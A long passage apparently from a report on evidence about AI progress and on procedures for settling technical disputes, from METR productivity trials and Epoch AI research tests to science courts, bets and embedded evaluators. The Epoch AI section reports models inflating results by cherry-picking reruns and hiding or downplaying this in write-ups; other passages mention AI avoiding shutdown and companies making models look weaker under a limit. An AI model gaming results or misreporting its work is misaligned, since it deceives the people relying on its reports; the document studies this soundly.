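The number of mentions measures how popular a problem is, not how deep. The count also doesn't show how often the models failed. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, at less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release was more informative, since OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or 9%. The total of 372 still overstates the number of complete solutions, because OpenAI counted 63% of those problems as fully solved and another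 27% as solved in special cases.

A 9% success rate is very high for problems that specialists had failed to solve. It is useful because people can easily discard the other 91%. The same rate would be useless in bookkeeping, because somebody would have to redo all the accounts to find the correct ones.

Mathematicians still disagree about how valuable the results are. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's solutions to very different problems "deeply creative", and recognised in both a favourite trick from papers Sauer had co-written. The shared trick could also be evidence that the model recombines human ideas, although human mathematicians do that too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new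 ideas. Daniel Litt is less sure that mathematicians will understand them. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Litt warns of, but does not predict, a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the unit distance result as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. That claim is now beyond reasonable doubt. A proof checker can't settle whether people will understand the contributions or find uses for them, because that depends on what people do next.

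### Nineteen per cent slower

Measuring how useful AI is at work is harder than checking a proof, because it requires knowing how long the same job would have taken without AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, most of which would take an hour or two. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without permission to use AI. This should spread hard and easy tasks evenly between the two groups, so any large difference in average time is probably due to the AI.

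The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about a fifth.

METR (2025) considered people's poor judgement of the speedup a much more robust lesson than the slowdown. That seems right, because the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and the result applied to 16 people using the tools of early 2025 on one kind of work. The gap between the speedup they believed they had and the measured slowdown was about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason to distrust testimonials about AI, including sincere ones from experts.

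METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned readers against posts that presented the 18% boost as proven.

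The new trial had wide intervals, but a worse problem was that many programmers now disliked working without AI so much that they refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the random draw. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One wrote about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer withholds the long task from a trial, the trial will find no saving.

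Lower pay probably also made refusals more common, and it was hard to time people who worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) raises METR's overall estimate of a 6% speedup to about 20% by filling in the missing tasks and people with deliberately generous assumptions.

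In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Both can be true if people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. But METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, so awareness of the bias may have made their answers more cautious.

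The first trial made it unreasonable to rely on users' impressions. After the second, people could no longer reasonably cite the first as a description of current tools. The trials have not produced a trustworthy figure for 2026, because it gets harder to find people willing to work without the tools as they improve.

Another approach is to give models real office work and grade it like an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. In a colleague's earlier, smaller attempt, AI had failed every task. A report that meets two thirds of the criteria may still need a person to find and fix the remaining problems, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI could replace 65% of the staff.

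### Research with no answer key

Many forecasts of very fast progress assume that AI will soon take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Models already do much of the programming for that research. The dispute is whether they can run a whole project, from the idea to a worthwhile result.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a way for a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

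On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. That figure fell to 15% after an adjustment for its method's slower training and for changes the rules didn't allow. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true level, even if the method does nothing. In its working, Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely.

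By the time Epoch AI published the test, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did better than the others, mostly by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Training on the paper should have made the task much easier, but the newer models still fell short of the original result, so they seem to have had trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

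This is strong evidence about these models, but only on one task. The comparison also sets a high bar, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and many competent human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would also have failed to match it. Having a group of human researchers attempt the same task would show how low 15% is.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different test, which Kirgis and colleagues ran in July 2026. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to a major conference but not yet published, so no model could have read the answers. The agents worked for six days with thousands of dollars' worth of computing and did all the engineering without help. The original authors graded the results and rejected both.

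Few people could have judged the work better than those authors, who had spent months on the same question. But they knew they were grading a machine, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also too few to show how often such agents would fail.

These difficulties are typical of open-ended research. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture knows beforehand what will count as success. A researcher looking for a better training method has to choose a fair comparison, decide whether a gain is larger than chance, find out whether someone else had the idea first, and persuade others that it matters. A grader has to repeat all of this, which can take almost as long as the research. Conference reviewers often disagree about the same paper.

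Testers can make grading easier by replacing the grader with a single number, such as a score after training. But a model can raise that number without discovering anything, as the reruns in Epoch AI's test show. If testers choose only tasks with easily checked answers, they leave out much of what researchers do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

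The results are compatible with AI contributing substantially to AI research. An agent that does all the engineering can save researchers a great deal of time, even if they have to supply the judgement. Also, the models Epoch AI tested first were no longer the newest by October.

### From mathematics to everything else

On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away.

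A main reason was rapid progress in fields where answers are easy to check. In mid-2025, AI systems were solving problems from a competition for school pupils. Less than 18 months later, they had solved five of the ten most-mentioned open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research could progress as quickly.

The argument depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Some of it does, because anyone can measure whether a program runs faster or a model predicts text better. But checking a Jacobian counterexample takes seconds, while checking a new training method means training models, often several times. Developers also improve models by rewarding them for right answers, which is far easier when a computer can check the answers. So one would expect the fastest progress in fields like mathematics, and the speed there is weaker evidence about fields where every check is slow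 or a matter of opinion.

But in 2024 the same reasoning might have led a sceptic to expect, wrongly, that models would do well in competitions and stay far from research. A model that gets good at mathematics may also pick up habits that help elsewhere, such as noticing its own mistakes. Nobody yet has good measurements of how much carries over.

One reader asked whether Patel had a "real job" that involved using AI every day, because the reader did and saw nothing of the kind. Patel (2026) agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models don't learn on the job as people do and that this limits their usefulness. The reader's experience is evidence about offices in 2026, but much weaker evidence about AI laboratories or models that do not exist yet. METR's first trial is also a reason for caution about anyone's impression, good or bad, of how much AI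 helps.

The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve so rapidly before 2029 that it became more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

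These two forecasts are closer than they sound, and both men thought so. The explosion happening before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's figure over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1 (50% against 20%), while its not happening by then would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1 (80% against 50%). Neither outcome would be enough to show which of them had reasoned better.

Their predictions for 2027 are more useful because people can check them soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If AI can't do these things by then, even Erdil's slower forecast was too fast.

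### Nanotechnology as a premise

Some forecasts of superhuman AI also predict which technologies it would invent, and molecular nanotechnology is a standard example. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks superhuman AI agents will probably produce "truly sci-fi technologies" a year or two after they take over invention. Cotra's examples are molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

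Epoch AI divides the argument into two claims. The first is that AI will quickly become far better than human experts once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could build such technologies within a few years. People have studied the second claim much less, although whether it is true must depend on how hard each technology is to build.

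Epoch AI proposes choosing a precisely defined technology and estimating how long AI would take to develop it, given explicit assumptions about how many copies of the AI there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can control. This is Drexler's exploratory engineering with a hypothetical AI workforce added. Epoch AI defends the method by citing two successes, Tsiolkovsky's rockets and Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, but admits that it chose these examples because they support its case. Both also come from the simple physics of spaceflight, where, as Szabo argued, such designs are far more dependable than in chemistry.

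A billion AIs that are each as good as a top human expert are easier to reason about than a superintelligence, because nobody knows how a superintelligence would think. If these expert-level AIs could build a nanofactory in a few years, smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might also succeed where expert-level ones fail, but the analysis would at least identify the step on which success depended.

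For molecular nanotechnology, the estimate can be made roughly from Snodin's 2022 guess that the world had come about 10% of the way in 35 years. At that pace the rest would take 315 years, so AI would have to speed the work up about 160 times to finish in two. If AI made all the thinking instantaneous but left experiments at their old pace, it could meet that deadline only if experiments made up less than 1% of the 315 years. In the laboratory, experiments have taken up far more of the time than that. Moriarty's group spent ten months getting a few poor images of diamond, and the Ottawa group's early attempts to prepare a probe inside the microscope took anything from a few hours to a month.

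The old pace is a poor guide to future progress in one respect, because it reflects small budgets and few people. AI could help with the lab work as well as the thinking. It could run thousands of microscopes day and night, each trying a different tool, and judge the images that people now judge. It could also check far more unwanted side reactions than the 354 that Freitas and Merkle considered.

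But some steps have to wait for others. In Drexler's plan, each generation of machines builds the next, stiffer one, so nobody can test the second generation before the first works. Better calculations would reduce the number of failed attempts, but someone would still have to check those calculations against real surfaces. A computer can check a proof completely, but it can check a chemical simulation only against the simulation's own approximations. The time needed therefore depends mainly on how many rounds of building and testing must happen in sequence and how long each takes. Neither Drexler's supporters nor AI forecasters have published a good estimate of either number.

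The technology may also be impossible, or too expensive to matter. Snodin's guesses imply only a 5 to 25% chance that the cheap, fast-reproducing kind is feasible. A clever enough AI would find out sooner whether it is, but could not make an infeasible technology feasible. Cotra's forecast could still hold without nanotechnology, since she gives it only as an example, but a scenario in which AI uses nanofactories to take over the world would need something else in their place.

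## 1967–2026: procedures for settling technical disputes

When experts disagree about a technology that nobody can test yet, officials usually appoint a committee. In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, argued in *Science* that committees were bad at settling such disputes because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He proposed a kind of trial instead. People have since tried bets, joint studies by opponents, surveys, and inspectors who work inside companies, and several are now used for AI.

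### A court for facts

Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the idea from that article. Kantrowitz wanted a hearing that dealt only with scientific facts and left moral and political choices to others. Nobody could be both advocate and judge, and the court would publish its results. In 1975 he added cross-examination. Journalists named it the "science court", and a task force under President Gerald Ford worked out the details in 1976:

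1. The court invites interested groups to propose cases and picks an advocate for each side, much as an agency picks a contractor.
2. Each advocate lists factual claims, and the other side accepts or disputes each one.
3. The advocates argue about the disputed claims and cross-examine each other. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields, who can follow the argument but have not taken a side.
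4. The judges publish the agreed claims, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of questions that nobody can answer yet.

The judges could rule on how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but not on how many cancers a country should accept in return for electricity. *Proposed Science Court* explains that their findings would stand only until new evidence came in.

About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia in September 1976, and leaders of the main American scientific societies endorsed a trial run, but no full-scale science court was ever held. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and his administration had other priorities. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part.

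Critics compared Kantrowitz's plan to Galileo's trial. Barry Casper made the better objection that choosing which factual questions to ask already involves political judgement. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk argues similarly that people can't debate the science separately from how they will use it, and calls Kantrowitz's version fairly elitist.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had proposed much the same procedure in 1973 and served on the task force. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes several small trials at universities. In one, Mazur refereed a dispute between scientists over whether the fields around power lines were dangerous. They had testified at the same hearings for three years but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Two of them sent Mazur a list of claims, which their opponents called vague and untestable. The two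 rewrote the list, and their opponents found it much better. Mazur stopped there because he had shown that a referee could isolate the factual questions.

In all the trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Nobody could resolve the few disputes that remained, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur therefore concluded that the court did not need judges, only a referee to help both sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. The trials were small, and an enthusiast ran or reported them, but Mazur's conclusion is more believable because he was giving up a central part of his own proposal.

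Mazur also thought the trials had answered Casper's objection, since the participants had no trouble separating facts from policy. That answers only part of the objection, because the choice of which factual question to study also matters. In 2003 Congress replaced a study of molecular manufacturing with one of self-assembly. Both addressed factual questions, but only the first could have helped settle the dispute.

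### Fact forums

Drexler adapted Kantrowitz's idea in *Engines of Creation* and called his version a fact forum. Each side would list its key points in order of importance. A referee would start at the top of each list and use argument, cross-examination and negotiation to find wording that both sides accepted. Where they still disagreed, a technical panel would write an opinion on what was known and what was uncertain. The forum would then publish the whole record, without recommending a policy.

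Taking the most important points first would have helped Drexler and Smalley. Smalley left his best objection, that few positioned reactions would work reliably, to the last letter of their exchange. A referee could have put it first. If Mazur's experience is a guide, the two men would have agreed that some positioned reactions work and that nobody needs a finger for every atom. The panel would then have had to report that nobody knew how many reactions would work reliably. The National Research Council's panel reached a similar conclusion in 2006, but without a statement that both sides had signed.

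### Betting on science

Robin Hanson, an economist who later wrote a critique of Drexler, proposed a different remedy while he was a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990), he complained that universities reward people for being popular rather than right. He wanted scientists to bet on disputed claims, so that those who were wrong would lose their stakes.

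In his system, an author words a question carefully and a judge agrees to answer it on a set date. For a question about rain next Monday, a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if it rains and the other pays $10 if it doesn't, so the bank takes no risk. People then trade the coupons. If the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%.

Judging a scientific question can cost more than a small market has available for it. Suppose a market holds $10, only a tenth of which can go to judging, and the judge charges $5. Hanson proposes gambling the $10 on a one-in-five chance of turning it into $50, a tenth of which would pay the judge. If the gamble fails, all the coupons become worthless and nobody needs the judge.

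Hanson's main example was Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists rejected for decades. Wegener could have offered a small bet on his theory at odds that implied a 20% chance it was right. Geologists who ridiculed the theory or called it impossible would then have had to bet against him or let the 20% stand as the public estimate.

Hanson's paper later inspired a real test. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) describes how economists in Stockholm set up markets on which psychology experiments would give the same result when other researchers repeated them. The market prices predicted the right outcome for 29 of 41 experiments, or 71%. When the economists asked the same traders beforehand, their answers were right 58% of the time. That is a useful improvement, but the markets covered questions that other researchers were about to answer.

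Questions that take decades to resolve are harder to settle this way, because betting on them offers little reward for careful research. Suppose a coupon that pays $100 if assemblers exist in thirty years costs $20, and a chemist thinks the true chance is 30%. The chemist expects a 50% profit, but over thirty years that is only about 1.4% a year on top of whatever the stake earns in the meantime. On a one-year question, the same difference of opinion would be worth 50% a year.

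### Why nobody used them for nanotechnology

The science court had lost its political support before Drexler published anything on the subject. A fact forum needed a sponsor that both sides trusted, and the Foresight Institute was too close to Drexler to be one. The institute published its quarrel with *Scientific American* online and presented the exchange as proof of the value of debate on the web. But the exchange had no referee, and neither side had to agree on anything.

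Mazur noticed that the side losing a policy fight always wanted a hearing and the winning side had to be pushed into one. The nanotechnology dispute fits this pattern well, since Drexler asked for a review and the researchers who already had the funding had little to gain from one. According to the Foresight Institute's *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin*, a partisan account, representatives of the National Nanotechnology Initiative said his ideas were "too far out" even for a feasibility study.

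Hanson wrote in 1990 that betting markets on scientific questions appeared to be legal only in Great Britain. His *Idea Futures* asks near the beginning when nano-assemblers will arrive. A market on that question would also have needed a definition of an assembler. If the definition were a machine that positions molecules under programmed control, the slow DNA printer of 2022 might have won the bet for Drexler's supporters. If it were a desktop factory, the bet would still be unsettled, and its price would be little evidence of whether single reactions work. Traders would have needed at least three markets, one each for the reaction, machine and factory claims.

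### A wager on ten tasks

Two people who agree on terms can bet without a market. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus is a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, while Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, expected rapid progress.

| Who can do this now | Tasks |
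|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check |

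If AI can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Judges acceptable to both will decide. They may count a task as done if AI could do it with roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built the system.

At those odds, Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. In Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning in January 2025. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weak evidence of how confident either man was. The bet is more useful as a written agreement about what would count as success, which Drexler and Smalley never had.

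*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. On 2 September 2026, he put the number solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). He is one of the two bettors, and wrote this before the autumn's results in mathematics. After OpenAI's computer-checked proofs in October, it is hard to argue that the task about proofs remains unsolved, although the terms require success on all 20 papers in a set. The judges could also reasonably count the new mathematics as a Nobel-calibre discovery.

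The requirement that AI succeed at eight of the ten tasks could make the bet's outcome depend on the judges' taste. If they find no AI novel worthy of a Pulitzer and no AI screenplay worthy of an Oscar, AI has to succeed at all the other tasks, and a single invented fact in an obituary could decide the bet. Reporting a separate verdict on each task would be more informative than only declaring a winner.

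Marcus says he also offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet on two forecasts of superhuman AI, and that Musk did not respond to either offer. Hanson had foreseen that people could refuse such bets without consequence, so he wanted it to become normal to ask anyone who makes a confident claim how much they have bet on it.

### Opponents who work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what evidence would support each side. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after a 2022 tournament revealed large disagreements between specialists and general forecasters. The institute published the study in 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

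The 22 participants formed two groups. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments), gave a median of 0.12%. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The institute wanted cruxes that would have an answer by 2030.

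A crux can bring people closer together. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 20%, and would raise it to 26% if the answer to some question is yes and lower it to 16% if the answer is no. If she thinks yes has a 40% chance, these average out to 20%, so she expects no change in her estimate on average. A sceptic who gives yes only a 10% chance expects her to end up at 17% on average. Good cruxes are therefore questions on which the two sides predict different answers and would change their minds a lot depending on the answer.

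The participants found few such cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. Dylan Matthews, in an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, concluded that a lack of information or exposure to other views could not explain the disagreement, because the participants had plenty of both.

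That seems right for these 22 people, but the institute had chosen them because they disagreed strongly, and the specialists also had different training from the superforecasters. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, through extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and about which kinds of harm to count.

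A less formal collaboration followed in November 2025 with *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It brought together two groups whose differing forecasts, published that April, had been widely read. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to transform the world within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and nanofactories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected gradual change, as with earlier technologies.

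The five authors agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that it might still fail at mundane tasks at the end of the decade, and that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about how likely that was.

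This is close to the list of shared claims that Mazur considered the most useful product of his trials. But the authors also agreed on many policies, including outside audits, more openness from developers and keeping AI out of control of critical systems. Kantrowitz had assumed that officials needed the facts settled before they could choose well, but the authors agreed on these precautions while still disagreeing about the most important fact.

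### Asking the experts

Surveys are much cheaper than any of these procedures, but their results depend heavily on whom the surveyors ask and what they ask. Two surveys from 2026 give very different impressions.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In *The AI expectations gap*, from October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

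These answers do not contradict each other, because one great discovery would be enough to satisfy Anthropic's question, while the institute's milestone would be delayed if people stayed ahead in even one occupation. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics, and Anthropic ran its surveys in August.

Working at an AI company could affect the staff's answers. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply, and employees gain if the company succeeds. They also see models months before the public does, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. Anthropic found that staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differ mostly in how fast they expect it to improve. Staff who didn't answer may also have had different views. If only half had responded, for example, the true share among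 all staff could be anywhere from 45.5% to 95.5%.

Members of an outside panel don't work for the industry they are judging, but the panel's accuracy still depends on who is chosen. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that were answered within a year or so, and that skill may not carry over to forecasts about 2047. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave AI about a 2% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it about 9%. AI achieved it in July 2025. One question isn't enough to tell which group is better in general, but it is a reason not to assume that independence from the industry guarantees accuracy.

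The surveyors could make later comparisons much easier by asking both groups the same questions, including some that will have answers within a year.

### Examiners inside the companies

Forecasters and bettors need someone to find out what the newest models can do, but outsiders often can't because the companies keep their strongest models private. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

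| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | METR's staff can look into much of what an employee could | Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Who may publish | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor, independently |
| What the company may withhold | Narrow passages, which it can require METR to remove | Confidential information, and it can also ask for a delay |

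Access like this helps with weak elicitation, where tests make a model look less capable than it is. When the Apple group reported in 2025 that models failed at long puzzles, Lawsen replied that the set-up was at fault. Evaluators who work alongside the developer's engineers can ask how to get a model's best performance before they record a failure. They can also notice things they weren't asked to look for, which is harder within an agreed scope.

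Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal authority to be there, METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. Evaluators who want another invitation have some reason to be polite, even if nobody edits their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A delay can also matter a great deal when companies replace their best models every few months, because a late report may describe a model few people still use.

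METR works with both companies, which makes its findings easier to compare, but a mistake in its methods could affect what the public learns about both. The participants in the 2023 study had hoped a finding from METR would help settle their disagreement about risk. Such a finding will persuade sceptics only if they trust that METR chose its own tests and that the published version leaves out nothing important.

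### Choosing the yardstick

People with the same access to a model may still disagree about what to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

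Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

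The measure's advantages are that it is a single number, needs no human graders, and usually changes smoothly as models grow, unlike all-or-nothing test scores. It is also closely related to the training loss that Du and colleagues used to define emergence.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results instead of training it to predict text. A model can get much better at proving theorems or operating a computer this way without predicting ordinary text any better, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more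 capable.

Even honest companies would have to agree on details that change the result. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's, it makes half as many predictions for the same passage. Two such models could give the whole passage the same probability and still have perplexities of 4 and 16. Measuring per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to choose the text, keep it out of the training data, and make sure nobody had trained a model to do badly on it. A company would gain by making its model look weaker under a limit, whereas on most tests it wants the model to look as capable as possible.

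Kaplan works for a competitor, but he has no obvious reason to underrate prediction error, since he led the 2020 research that made it a standard way to forecast how models improve with size. His objections are strongest against using perplexity as the only limit. A company could report it alongside tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and outside evaluators could run those tests on the same model. The companies would then have to agree on which abilities to test and what level of each is too high.
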